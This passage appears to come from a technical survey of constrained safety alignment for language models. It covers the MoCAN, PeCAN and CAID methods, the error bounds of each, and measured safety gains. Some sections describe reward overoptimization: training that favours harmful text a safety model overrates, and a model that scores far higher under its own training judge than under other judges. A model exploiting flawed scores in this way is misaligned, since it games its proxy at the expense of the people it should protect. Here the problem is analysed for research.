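$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\left(\frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The first ratio is the factor by which helpfulness training changed a response's probability, and the second is the factor by which safety training changed it. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the exponent on the second ratio. At $\lambda=0$ the policy is the helpfulness-trained model. At $\lambda^*=0.959$ the product gives the three responses probabilities of 0.29, 0.43 and 0.28, the same values that the scores gave.

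The preliminary models can have their own KL coefficients, $\beta_r$ and $\beta_g$. The implied scores are then $\beta_r\ln(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta_g\ln(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the best policy for a final coefficient $\beta$ is

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta_r/\beta}\left(\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda\beta_g/\beta}.$$

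To find $\lambda^*$, one minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta_r/\beta}\left(\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda\beta_g/\beta}\right]\right]+\lambda\,\frac{\beta_g d-b}{\beta}.$$

This form lets a developer reuse models that someone else aligned, provided those models started from the same reference model and their coefficients are known. One pair of preliminary models can also serve several values of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues trained their pair at $\beta=0.1$ and ran the final fit at 0.1 or 0.025. At 0.025, the exponents are 4 and $4\lambda$. The PeCAN model behind their published sample responses used $\beta=0.025$ and $\lambda=3.2$, so by this formula its safety ratio has an exponent of 12.8, which also multiplies any error in the safety-trained model's log-probabilities by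 12.8.

### Skipping the final fit

The best policy is a product of three available models, so one could try to generate text from the product directly. The usual way is to combine the models' logits, which are their unnormalized log-probabilities for the next token. With equal coefficients, this means adding $\lambda$ times the difference between the safety-trained and reference logits to the helpfulness-trained logits, then sampling the next token from the result.

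Two earlier methods do this in related settings. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combines one aligned model with its reference model to imitate training with a different $\beta$. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines models trained for different goals, using weights that sum to one. PeCAN's weights are 1 and $\lambda$. Dividing both by $1+\lambda$ would make them sum to one but also multiply the KL coefficient by $1+\lambda$. In the example, the safety gain would then be only 0.27.

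Even with the right weights, combining token by token is an approximation. Suppose the first token of a response in the example determines whether it is an answer or a refusal, and the second determines whether an answer is full or cautious. At $\lambda^*$, the token-level rule gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20 instead of 0.29, 0.43 and 0.28. The safety gain is 0.35, below the required 0.5.

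The error comes from normalizing at every token. Once an answer has begun, the helpfulness-trained model usually makes it full and the safety-trained model usually makes it cautious. Because the models assign different probabilities to these two continuations, the combined weights add up to only 0.63. In the exact product, that low total makes beginning an answer less likely. The token-level rule rescales the total to 1, so it chooses the first token as if both models assigned the same probabilities to what follows.

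Exact sampling would multiply each token's weight by a factor that depends on every possible continuation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives such a factor for a simpler problem, raising one model's probabilities for whole texts to a power. The factor disappears only at the last token. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that raising each next-token distribution to the power gives a different result. *Power-SMC* (2026) likewise attributes the difference to normalizing at each token instead of once per text.

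Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how large the error can be. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting distributions. The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with a word that suits both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" had a correlation of 0.958 with the product over whole texts and 0.090 with the token-level product.

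Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial texts at once, gives each a weight that corrects for the token-level rule, and periodically replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. The results approach the exact product as the number of texts grows, but each text needs its own computation.

The approximation can still be good enough in practice. On a summarization task, Liu, Guo and colleagues found that their combined models performed much like models retrained at the corresponding $\beta$. In a setting close to PeCAN's, Shi and colleagues combined two DPO models, one trained on quality comparisons and the other on safety comparisons, both starting from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The combination did slightly worse than retraining for each weighting. They acknowledge that token-level decoding may reduce performance.

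Large exponents are riskier. Liu, Guo and colleagues saw text become incoherent when they used an exponent of 10 on the ratio of the aligned model to the reference model, and PeCAN's exponent is 12.8. Combining two models also doubled the time and memory needed to generate text, so combining PeCAN's three would roughly triple them. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using the combination to find promising settings and then retraining only at those. A developer using PeCAN could test a few margins this way before running the final fit.

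### When the preliminary models are not exact optima

The derivation assumes that both preliminary models are exact optima, but a network trained on a limited number of pairs will not reach the optimum exactly. PeCAN is more prone to this problem than MoCAN because human choices come without known probabilities to use as soft labels. The preliminary models can therefore memorize the labels and imply score differences that are too large.

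Shi and colleagues prove that, when the weights sum to one, the loss from combining imperfect models is at most proportional to the largest error in any model's log-probabilities over all possible responses. A good average fit therefore does not guarantee a small loss, since a large error on one response can make the bound useless.

Huang and colleagues checked their implied scores with reliability diagrams, which group test pairs by the predicted probability that one response wins and plot how often annotators actually chose it. If the predictions are well calibrated, responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. Overall, the scoring models used in MoCAN were better calibrated than the log-ratios used in PeCAN. Huang and colleagues say this partly explains why PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in their comparisons.

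The difference in the diagrams could come from the data rather than from log-ratios themselves, because the scoring models came from the Safe RLHF project, which used a much larger dataset. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) makes a fairer comparison by training both kinds of model on the same summarization preferences in the same order. DPO's implied scores still had lower validation accuracy, across three model sizes and four random seeds. One suggested reason is that the loss for an ordinary reward model applies only at the end of the text, while DPO's applies to every token. Another is that a difference of log-probabilities may be harder to optimize.

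The gap also appears in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which tested both kinds of score in five settings that differed from the training data. DPO's implied scores were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. PeCAN may face a similar shift if another model wrote the responses in the preference data, because the multiplier depends on scores for new responses that the reference model generates.

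These accuracy tests check only which response has the higher score. PeCAN also needs the size of the difference to be right, and a model can rank every pair correctly while doubling every difference.

### How score errors reach the final model

Errors in the implied scores enter PeCAN twice, through the multiplier and through the pseudo-preferences. Suppose the safety-trained model is overconfident and its implied safety scores are twice the true ones. In the three-response example, a developer who requires a safety gain of 0.5 gets $\lambda=0.39$. Since the pseudo-preferences also use the doubled scores, the final policy is the one that the true scores would give with a multiplier of 0.78, and its true safety gain is only 0.25.

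Doubling the implied rewards instead does less harm. The search raises the multiplier to 1.59 to compensate, and the policy still gains 0.5 in safety. Its objective falls slightly, from 0.919 to 0.906, because it moves further from the reference model than it should.

A developer can correct this kind of error by multiplying each implied score by its own constant factor, chosen so that the predicted win probabilities match annotators' choices in held-out comparisons. This is the same as changing $\beta_r$ or $\beta_g$, so the formula for different coefficients already allows for it. But a constant factor cannot correct errors that vary between responses, such as a safety score that is too high only for polite but harmful answers. The same factor also may not suit both stages, since overconfidence is probably worse on the training pairs, which the final fit reuses, than on the new responses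 used to determine the multiplier.

Nobody has shown that PeCAN meets its margin in practice. Huang and colleagues left it out of their test of the safety constraint because it does not use reward or safety models. They compared it with other methods only through win rates judged by GPT-4. They could have scored its responses with the safety model they already had for MoCAN. Checking the margin with PeCAN's own implied scores would not be enough, because errors in those scores carry over to the final model. In the example with doubled safety scores, that check would give a gain of 0.5 when the true gain is 0.25.

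## Guarantees when the scores and the network are imperfect

The exact solution assumes that the scores are exact and that training can reach any distribution over responses. Neither assumption holds for a real model. Huang and colleagues bound the effect of inexact scores, and Zhang and colleagues bound the effect of using a network that can't represent every distribution.

### Accuracy on pairs of responses

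Write $\hat g$ for the estimated safety score and $g$ for the true one. To measure the error, Huang and colleagues draw two independent responses to the same prompt from the reference model and compare the true score difference with the estimated one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\big(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_0)\big)-\big(\hat g(x,y_1)-\hat g(x,y_0)\big)\big|^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon_g^2.$$

A similar condition with $\varepsilon_r$ applies to the reward. Both conditions must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the preference data used to fit the scores. A shift that depends only on the prompt does not count as an error because it cancels. The mean squared difference of two independent draws is twice their variance, so $\rho_g=\varepsilon_g/\sqrt2$ is the typical size of the error among responses to one prompt.

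More preference data makes the scores more accurate in this sense. Huang and colleagues cite a result for bounded scores fitted by choosing the best of $|\mathcal R|$ candidate functions. With $N$ comparisons, $\varepsilon_g^2$ is of order $\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/N$, so reducing $\varepsilon_g$ tenfold requires 100 times as many comparisons.

That rate omits a constant that can grow exponentially with the range of the scores. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* gives this constant explicitly for scores that are linear in known features. If no score exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the error bound is proportional to $2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}$, which is 9.5 for $B=1$ and $2.4\times10^{17}$ for $B=20$. This is a worst case, but score gaps of 10 and 20 points do produce nearly the same human comparisons and nearly the same soft labels.

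### The stability theorem

Let $\hat\pi$ be the exact solution of the constrained problem with the estimated scores, and let $\pi^*$ be the solution with the true ones. The theorem assumes that the estimated problem is strictly feasible and that $\pi^*$ meets the estimated constraint. The error then depends on how far each policy is from the reference model, through the factor

$$a(\pi)=\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(\pi)}{2}},\qquad 1+\chi^2(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

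With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\big(a(\hat\pi)+a(\pi^*)\big)\,\varepsilon_r,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;\ge\;b-\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}+a(\hat\pi)\Big)\,\varepsilon_g.$$

Huang and colleagues write the factors with a divergence $D_2$ that equals half the usual $\chi^2$.

The safety bound starts from the fact that $\hat\pi$ gains at least $b$ according to $\hat g$. Its true gain differs from this estimated gain by the average of the error $g-\hat g$ under $\hat\pi$ minus the average under the reference model. Subtracting each prompt's average error leaves this difference unchanged, because that average is the same under both policies. The remaining error has typical size $\rho_g$ under the reference model. Its average under $\hat\pi$ equals the average under the reference model of the error times the probability ratio $\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$,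 which is at most $\rho_g\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\hat\pi)}$ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

The reward bound comes from comparing $\hat\pi$ with $\pi^*$. $\hat\pi$ maximizes the estimated objective over the policies that meet the estimated constraint, and $\pi^*$ is one of them, so $\hat\pi$ has at least as high an estimated objective as $\pi^*$. Replacing the estimated reward with the true one adds one error term for each policy.

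The safety bound is looser than it needs to be. After subtracting the prompt averages, the error averages exactly zero under the reference model, but the proof allows a full $\rho_g$ for it. Keeping the zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;\ge\;b-\rho_g\sqrt{\chi^2(\hat\pi)}.$$

The sharper allowance is zero when the policy equals the reference model, as it should be, because the true gain there is zero regardless of the scores. In the three-response example, $\chi^2(\pi^*)=0.18$. For a policy at that distance, the published allowance is $2.09\,\rho_g$ and the sharper one is $0.42\,\rho_g$.

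The theorem also assumes the multiplier is exact, since $\hat\pi$ is the solution computed with exact expectations rather than sample averages. Chittepu and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for the multiplier. They treat the scores as fixed and bounded, and search for the multiplier within a bounded interval.

### When the true optimum fails the estimated constraint

The assumption that $\pi^*$ meets the estimated constraint can easily fail. When the constraint binds, $\pi^*$ gains exactly $b$, so the assumption fails if its gain is underestimated by any amount. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, this happens half the time.

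Suppose the safety model in the three-response example rates a refusal at 1.9 instead of 2. The estimated gain of $\pi^*$ is then 0.492, below the required 0.5, so the theorem no longer applies. However, the search returns a multiplier of 0.99 instead of 0.96, and the resulting policy has a true gain of 0.507, still above the required 0.5, and an objective only about 0.007 lower.

Relaxing the margin slightly restores the guarantee. Let $s$ be the amount by which the estimated gain of $\pi^*$ might fall short, which is at most $\rho_g\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*)}$. If the developer solves the estimated problem with margin $b-s$, then $\pi^*$ is feasible again. The reward bound holds as before, but the guaranteed safety gain falls by $s$.

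If the developer keeps the margin at $b$, the price appears in the objective instead. The natural comparison is then the true optimum for a slightly larger margin, $b+s$, which still meets the estimated constraint if its own error is at most $s$. Write $J^*(b)$ for the best true objective at margin $b$. Zhang and colleagues use this function in their proofs, and it is concave with slope $-\lambda^*$. Hence

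$$J^*(b)-J^*(b+s)\;\le\;\lambda^*_{b+s}\,s,$$

where $\lambda^*_{b+s}$ is the optimal multiplier at the larger margin. For small $s$, the extra loss is about $\lambda^*s$.

If the estimated scores can overstate the gain by at most $t$, a developer can ensure a true gain of at least $b$ by requiring an estimated gain of $b+t$. By the same argument, this lowers the objective by about $\lambda^*(s+t)$, plus the reward error. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* includes a conservative version of this kind with certified feasibility.

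### How large the chi-squared factor can be

The bounds are informative only if $\chi^2$ is moderate. If the policy puts all its probability on a share $q$ of the reference model's responses and keeps their relative frequencies, then $1+\chi^2=1/q$. The table shows how much safety the bounds allow the policy to lose when the typical score error is half a point.

| Share of reference responses kept | $1+\chi^2$ | Published allowance | Sharper allowance |
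|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 50.5 | 50.0 |

Keeping the best 1% of responses is modest for this kind of training, about as selective as choosing the best of 128 samples. Even so, the allowance is as large as a margin of 5.

The factor can be much larger at $\beta=0.1$. If the combined scores of the responses to a prompt span $R$ points, then

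$$\chi^2\;\le\;\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{R}{2\beta}\Big).$$

For $R=1$, this bound is 5,500, the same as the earlier sampling bound. For $R=40$, roughly the span of the safety scores in the experiments, it is about $10^{173}$. The factor reaches that bound only if the highest-scoring responses have a total probability of about $10^{-174}$ under the reference model. A single text of 300 tokens can easily be that improbable, but usually many texts are about equally good and their probabilities add up. The actual factor is therefore far smaller, though nobody has measured it. Huang and colleagues note only that it is finite when the scores are bounded.

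The true gain can fall far below the estimated one even when the typical error is small, so the size of the bound is not just due to a crude proof. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful text that the safety model overrates by 20 points, and the model is exact on everything else. The typical error is 0.2. If the overrated score leads training to put half the policy's probability on such text, the true gain is 10 points below the estimated one. Here $\chi^2$ is about 2,500, so the sharper bound also gives $50\times0.2=10$. Optimization favors responses that the scores overrate, so errors of this kind are more likely than random ones.

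An assumption about how the scores behave can replace the chi-squared factor. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* assumes the scores are linear in known features and bounds the error using the policy's average features. The bound is tight in directions where the training comparisons vary a lot, so a policy can move far from the reference model in those directions at little risk. But the paper warns that its confidence bound does not automatically extend to neural reward models whose features are trained along with the scores. The paper also assumes exact access to the tilted policy.

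### A multiplier that is wrong for the network

Even with exact scores, $\lambda^*$ can be the wrong multiplier for a particular network. In the three-response example, suppose the network can change how often it refuses but not the odds of a full answer to a cautious one, which stay at the reference model's 5 to 3.

If this network refuses with probability $q$, its average slack is $2.25q-0.95$, so it must refuse at least 42% of the time to meet the safety constraint. Training it for the combined score at $\lambda^*=0.959$ gives only $q=0.30$, which yields a safety gain of 0.22 instead of the required 0.5.

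The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is right for a policy that can shift probability from full answers to cautious ones, which improves safety with little loss of reward. This network can become safer only by refusing more often, which loses more reward per unit of safety. It needs a multiplier of 1.20 to meet the constraint, and its objective is then 0.811 instead of 0.919.

Let $D_\Theta(\lambda)$ be the network's dual function, the highest value of the Lagrangian that any of its parameter settings reaches at $\lambda$, and let $\lambda_\Theta$ be the minimizer of $D_\Theta$. The network can represent only some policies, so $D_\Theta$ never exceeds $D$. $D_\Theta$ is still convex, but it has no closed form, so finding $\lambda_\Theta$ requires training the network.

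### The parametrization gap

Zhang and colleagues describe the network's limits with one number, the parametrization gap $\nu$. For every policy $\pi$, some parameter setting $\theta$ must satisfy two conditions on every prompt:

$$\sum_y\big|\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big|\le\nu,\qquad
\big|D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big|\le\nu.$$

The sum of absolute differences lies between 0 and 2. The KL condition is often stricter for long texts. For example, if a policy always gives a response with probability $e^{-300}$ under the reference model, moving 0.1% of the policy's probability to ordinary responses changes the sum by 0.002 and the KL divergence by about 0.3.

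Zhang and colleagues say a small gap is reasonable because large networks can approximate any function of the relevant kind and because aligned models stay close to the reference model. The first reason applies poorly to their experiments, where they train only small added matrices of rank 8. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate $\nu$ for any model.

Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of the reward and the slack. Moving from a policy to the nearest one that the network can represent changes the average reward by at most $M\nu$, the weighted slack by at most $\lambda M\nu$ and the KL penalty by at most $\beta\nu$. The two dual functions therefore satisfy

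$$0\;\le\;D(\lambda)-D_\Theta(\lambda)\;\le\;(M+\beta+M\lambda)\,\nu.$$

The duality gap of the network's own problem is also at most proportional to $\nu$. If $P_\Theta$ is the best objective among the network's policies that meet the constraint, then

$$0\;\le\;D_\Theta(\lambda_\Theta)-P_\Theta\;\le\;(M+\beta+M\lambda_\nu)\,\nu,$$

where $\lambda_\nu$ is the optimal multiplier over all distributions when the margin is $b+M\nu$. The proof uses this larger margin as a buffer. It takes the best distribution at margin $b+M\nu$ and the network policy nearest to it. That policy loses at most $M\nu$ of safety, so it still gains at least $b$. The approximation lowers the objective by at most $(M+\beta)\nu$, and the buffer accounts for the remaining $\lambda_\nu M\nu$. The network must be able to exceed the original margin by more than $M\nu$, which rules out very limited networks like the one above.

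*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound for models that write database queries. It sets absolute thresholds, such as a correct format in 95% of responses. The multipliers change during training, so the method doesn't need the solution over all distributions.

A small duality gap does not show that training at $\lambda^*$ gives a good policy. That requires a separate bound on the policy itself.

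### The error of the one-shot policy

Suppose training finds the network policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. Let $\kappa_{\max}$ be an upper bound on the curvature of $D$. Zhang and colleagues prove that this policy's average slack differs from that of the true optimum by at most

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\kappa_{\max}\,(M+\beta+M\lambda^*)\,\nu}.$$

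Their proof uses the function $J^*(b)$ and extra feasibility conditions, but there is a shorter argument. Call the policy's shortfall $\Delta=D(\lambda^*)-L(\pi_\theta,\lambda^*)$. The Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so changing the multiplier by any amount $t$ gives

$$D(\lambda^*)-\Delta+t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[h]\;=\;L(\pi_\theta,\lambda^*+t)\;\le\;D(\lambda^*+t)\;\le\;D(\lambda^*)+t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h]+\tfrac12\kappa_{\max}t^2.$$

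Choosing the $t$ that makes this tightest, with either sign, shows that the slack error is at most $\sqrt{2\kappa_{\max}\Delta}$. Since $\Delta$ is at most $(M+\beta+M\lambda^*)\nu$, the published bound follows.

The objective falls short of the optimum by $\Delta$ plus $\lambda^*$ times the difference in average slack, by the earlier formula for the loss from choosing another policy. The size of this error is therefore at most $\Delta+\lambda^*\sqrt{2\kappa_{\max}\Delta}$. The printed theorem omits the factor $\lambda^*$ before the square root, although the proof includes it. The factor is needed because it converts units of safety into units of reward, and the printed bound is too small when $\lambda^*$ exceeds 1.

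For the network that can only refuse more, the shortfall is 0.073 and the curvature is at most about 1.46, so the slack error is at most 0.46; the actual error is 0.28. The bound based on $\nu$ is much weaker. The policy that always gives the cautious answer is the hardest for this network to approximate, so $\nu=1.25$. With this value, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 6.1 and a slack error of up to 4.2, which is more than the full range of the slack.

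For a real model, the bound is useful only when $\nu$ is very small. Suppose $M=20$, $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda^*=1$ and $\kappa_{\max}=7.4$, the largest curvature estimated earlier. If $\nu=0.01$, which means that half a percent of the probability is in the wrong place, the bound allows an error of up to 2.4 safety points. To guarantee an error below 1 point, $\nu$ must be below 0.0017.

The square-root bound is a worst case. By the identity for the Lagrangian, the shortfall equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi_\theta$ from the tilted policy. If the network can match every probability under the tilted policy to within 1%, that divergence is at most 0.0001. For safety scores between −20 and 20, the slack error is then at most 0.28 points, and this bound shrinks in proportion to the mismatch. The network also needs to approximate only the tilted policy at $\lambda^*$, rather than every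 policy, as the definition of $\nu$ requires.

The identity can be used to measure the trained model's shortfall, including any caused by stopping early or by the DPO fit reaching a different compromise. The shortfall is the estimated $D(\lambda^*)$ minus $L(\pi_\theta,\lambda^*)$, which is the average of $r+\lambda^*h-\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. The plug-in estimate of $D$ is too low when the sample is small, so a small measured shortfall is weaker evidence than a large one.

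### CAID

Zhang and colleagues propose to keep adjusting the multiplier while training the network. Their method is constrained alignment via iterative dualization, or CAID:

1. Start from the one-shot multiplier $\lambda^*$ and train the model at that value.
2. Sample responses from the trained model, score them, and compute the average slack $u=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]-b$.
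3. Set $\lambda$ to $\max\{0,\lambda-\eta u\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Generate new pseudo-preferences for the new $\lambda$, train the model again, and return to step 2.

Constrained DPO uses the same loop, but CAID starts from the closed-form multiplier, keeps $\lambda$ non-negative and makes only one pass over the data at each value of $\lambda$. The published pseudocode measures the first slack on the reference model, where it is always $-b$. When the margin $b$ is positive, the first update would therefore raise the multiplier by $\eta b$ even if the multiplier were already correct. The reported costs suggest that the experiments followed the order above, with four training passes and three extra rounds of sampling. Each pass took about 40 minutes and each extra round about 50, so training took about 160 minutes and the updates added about 150.

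CAID also has a version without scoring models. It computes the slack from the safety-trained model's log-ratios, as PeCAN does, but averages them over the current model's responses.

In the example network, exact training with $\eta=0.5$ gives these results:

| Updates | Multiplier | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.48 |

The updates approach the network's own multiplier of 1.20. They work because the slack comes from the model the developer will use, so it reflects that model's limits.

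### Comparing the bounds

For the network policy at $\lambda_\Theta$, which CAID aims for, Zhang and colleagues bound the slack error by

$$2\sqrt{\Big(\kappa_{\max}+\frac{\kappa_{\max}^2}{\kappa_{\min}}\Big)(M+\beta+M\lambda_\Theta)\,\nu},$$

where $\kappa_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the curvature of $D$ near $\lambda^*$. The objective error is at most $\lambda_\Theta$ times this plus a term proportional to $\nu$.

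Both methods therefore have errors of order $\sqrt\nu$, but the one-shot bound has the smaller constant. If the two multipliers are about equal, the iterative bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2(1+\kappa_{\max}/\kappa_{\min})}$, which is at least 2 and is 3.9 for curvatures between 1.1 and 7.4. The curvature ratio appears because the iterative proof must account for the distance between $\lambda_\Theta$ and $\lambda^*$, which can be large where the dual function is flat. The one-shot proof doesn't need this step because it compares two policies at the same multiplier.

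These bounds give no reason to expect CAID to do better, but a worse upper bound does not mean a worse method. There is also a direct argument for iteration. If a single network policy maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda_\Theta$, the slope of $D_\Theta$ there is that policy's average slack. At a minimum with positive $\lambda_\Theta$, the slope is zero, so the policy meets the constraint exactly, whatever the value of $\nu$. The published bound does not use this fact. The argument fails when several policies tie. This happened with the earlier network that could only refuse or maximize reward, so training at the best multiplier could still return the unsafe policy.

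A further theorem by Zhang and colleagues allows for noisy slack measurements and imperfect training. Suppose each training run comes within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the highest Lagrangian, and let $S^2$ bound the mean square of the measured slack. Inside the square root of the iterative bound, the proof adds

$$\frac{\kappa_{\max}^2}{\kappa_{\min}}\Big(\frac{\eta S^2}{2}+\epsilon_{\text{app}}\Big).$$

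The printed statement has 2 where it should have $\kappa_{\max}^2$. For a curvature of 7.4, this makes the value 27 times too small. The result also applies to the best multiplier found in a long run, whereas the experiments make three updates. It describes the policy that perfect training would produce at that multiplier, so it accounts for how incomplete training affects the search for the multiplier, but not how it affects the final model.

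### Errors that no theorem covers together

Four kinds of error separate a trained model from the exact solution. The developer estimates averages from samples, the scores are inexact, the network cannot represent every policy, and training stops before it reaches the best policy the network can represent. Each theorem covers only some of these errors.

| Result | Sampling | Scores | Network | Incomplete training |
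|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability theorem of Huang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Multiplier guarantee of Chittepu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* | No | Yes | No | No |
| One-shot and iterative bounds of Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Noisy-update theorem of Zhang and colleagues | Only in measuring slack | No | Yes | Only in the search for $\lambda$ |

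Zhang and colleagues leave robustness, sample complexity and the preference-based version to future work.

Errors can also cancel. In the three-response example, estimating the multiplier from four responses per prompt gives 1.07, which is too high. But the network that can only refuse more needs a multiplier above $\lambda^*$, so the overestimate raises its gain from 0.22 at the exact $\lambda^*$ to 0.35. With two responses per prompt, the multiplier is 1.51 and the gain is 0.89, well above the required 0.5. So even if a trained model's gain matches the required margin, that doesn't prove that the estimated multiplier was accurate or that the network came close to the tilted policy.

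A developer who only needs to check safety can do so without most of these theorems by sampling responses from the finished model and scoring them. The estimated average safety gain has only ordinary sampling error, regardless of how network limits, early stopping and multiplier error affected the model. Errors in the scores remain a problem, because neither this check nor CAID's updates can detect harmful responses that the safety model overrates. Finding those responses requires new human judgments of the trained model's output.

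## Measured safety and helpfulness

Two teams with three authors in common trained models at a computed multiplier and measured how much safer the models became. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found gains close to the predictions. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the same one-shot method and missed the margin by up to 2.7 points. A third team scored MoCAN models with a different safety model and found that a much larger multiplier made them only slightly safer.

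### Predicted and measured gains in 2024

Huang and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which can give both harmless and unsafe answers. They took their scores from Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models, called Beaver. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with $\beta=0.1$ and evaluated on the prompts from its roughly 3,000 test pairs.

They trained a MoCAN model at each of eight multipliers. Each model wrote two responses to every distinct test prompt, and the same safety model scored them. The intervals below come from resampling the test results 1,000 times. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

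| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Predicted gain | Measured gain, 95% interval | Middle of interval minus prediction | Predicted gain per unit of $\lambda$, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | +0.23 | – |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | +0.26 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | +0.38 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | −0.04 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | +0.41 | 4.3 |
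| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | −0.11 | 3.3 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | −0.16 | 2.5 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | −0.20 | 1.1 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval, although the one at $\lambda=2.0$ is at its upper edge. The other two, at 0.50 and 0.90, fall below the interval, so those models were safer than predicted. On average, the predictions are 0.22 points from the middle of the interval, over a range of nearly 7 points. This is a good result for a calculation that uses only the reference model's responses.

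A model may miss its margin even when the prediction is inside the interval. At four multipliers, the interval's midpoint is below the prediction, by up to 0.20 points. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the constraints as "nearly satisfied".

The 95% intervals account only for variation from the choice of test prompts and responses. They leave out sampling error in the prediction itself and differences between training runs, since only one model was trained for each multiplier. The two predictions out of eight that fall outside their intervals are therefore weak evidence of a systematic error.

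The last column gives the average curvature of the dual function, so an error in $\lambda$ matters far more around 0.5 than around 2.0. The measured excess of 0.38 points at $\lambda=0.5$ corresponds to an error in $\lambda$ of only about 0.05, while the smaller shortfall of 0.20 points at $\lambda=2.0$ corresponds to an error of about 0.17.

### The limits of scoring with the training model

This experiment used the same safety model to determine the multiplier, generate the training labels and measure the result. It is a sound test of whether optimization brings a real network to the average safety score that the dual function predicts. It doesn't test whether the network is safe, because harmful responses that the safety model scores too highly raise both the predicted and the measured gain.

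Kim and colleagues, who developed SafeDPO, show that this kind of scoring can be misleading. They evaluated a model trained with Safe RLHF using the first-round Beaver models, which closely resemble the ones that scored its outputs during training. Its average harmlessness was 11.8, against 7.7 for SafeDPO, and its helpfulness was 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 1.3. The large lead disappeared when they used a later pair of Beaver models or GPT-4 as the judge.

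MoCAN is probably less likely than Safe RLHF to learn to produce text that the scoring models overrate. Safe RLHF repeatedly generates responses and reinforces those that score well, so it can find such text, whereas MoCAN learns from labels on a fixed set of responses. But MoCAN's labels still contain the safety model's errors, and both the 2024 and the 2025 tests used the first-round Beaver models for training and evaluation.

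### Win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each trained model's responses with those of the reference model. They compared safety on the evaluation prompts from Safe RLHF and helpfulness on ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The helpfulness comparison therefore also tests whether safety training made the model less helpful on harmless requests.

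The comparison included all eight MoCAN models, as well as PeCAN models at four multipliers from 0.15 to 3.2, which Huang and colleagues label on their conference poster. The baselines were DPO on helpfulness labels alone, DPO on safety labels alone, and the published Safe RLHF model. The win rates appear only as points on a plot, without numbers or confidence intervals.

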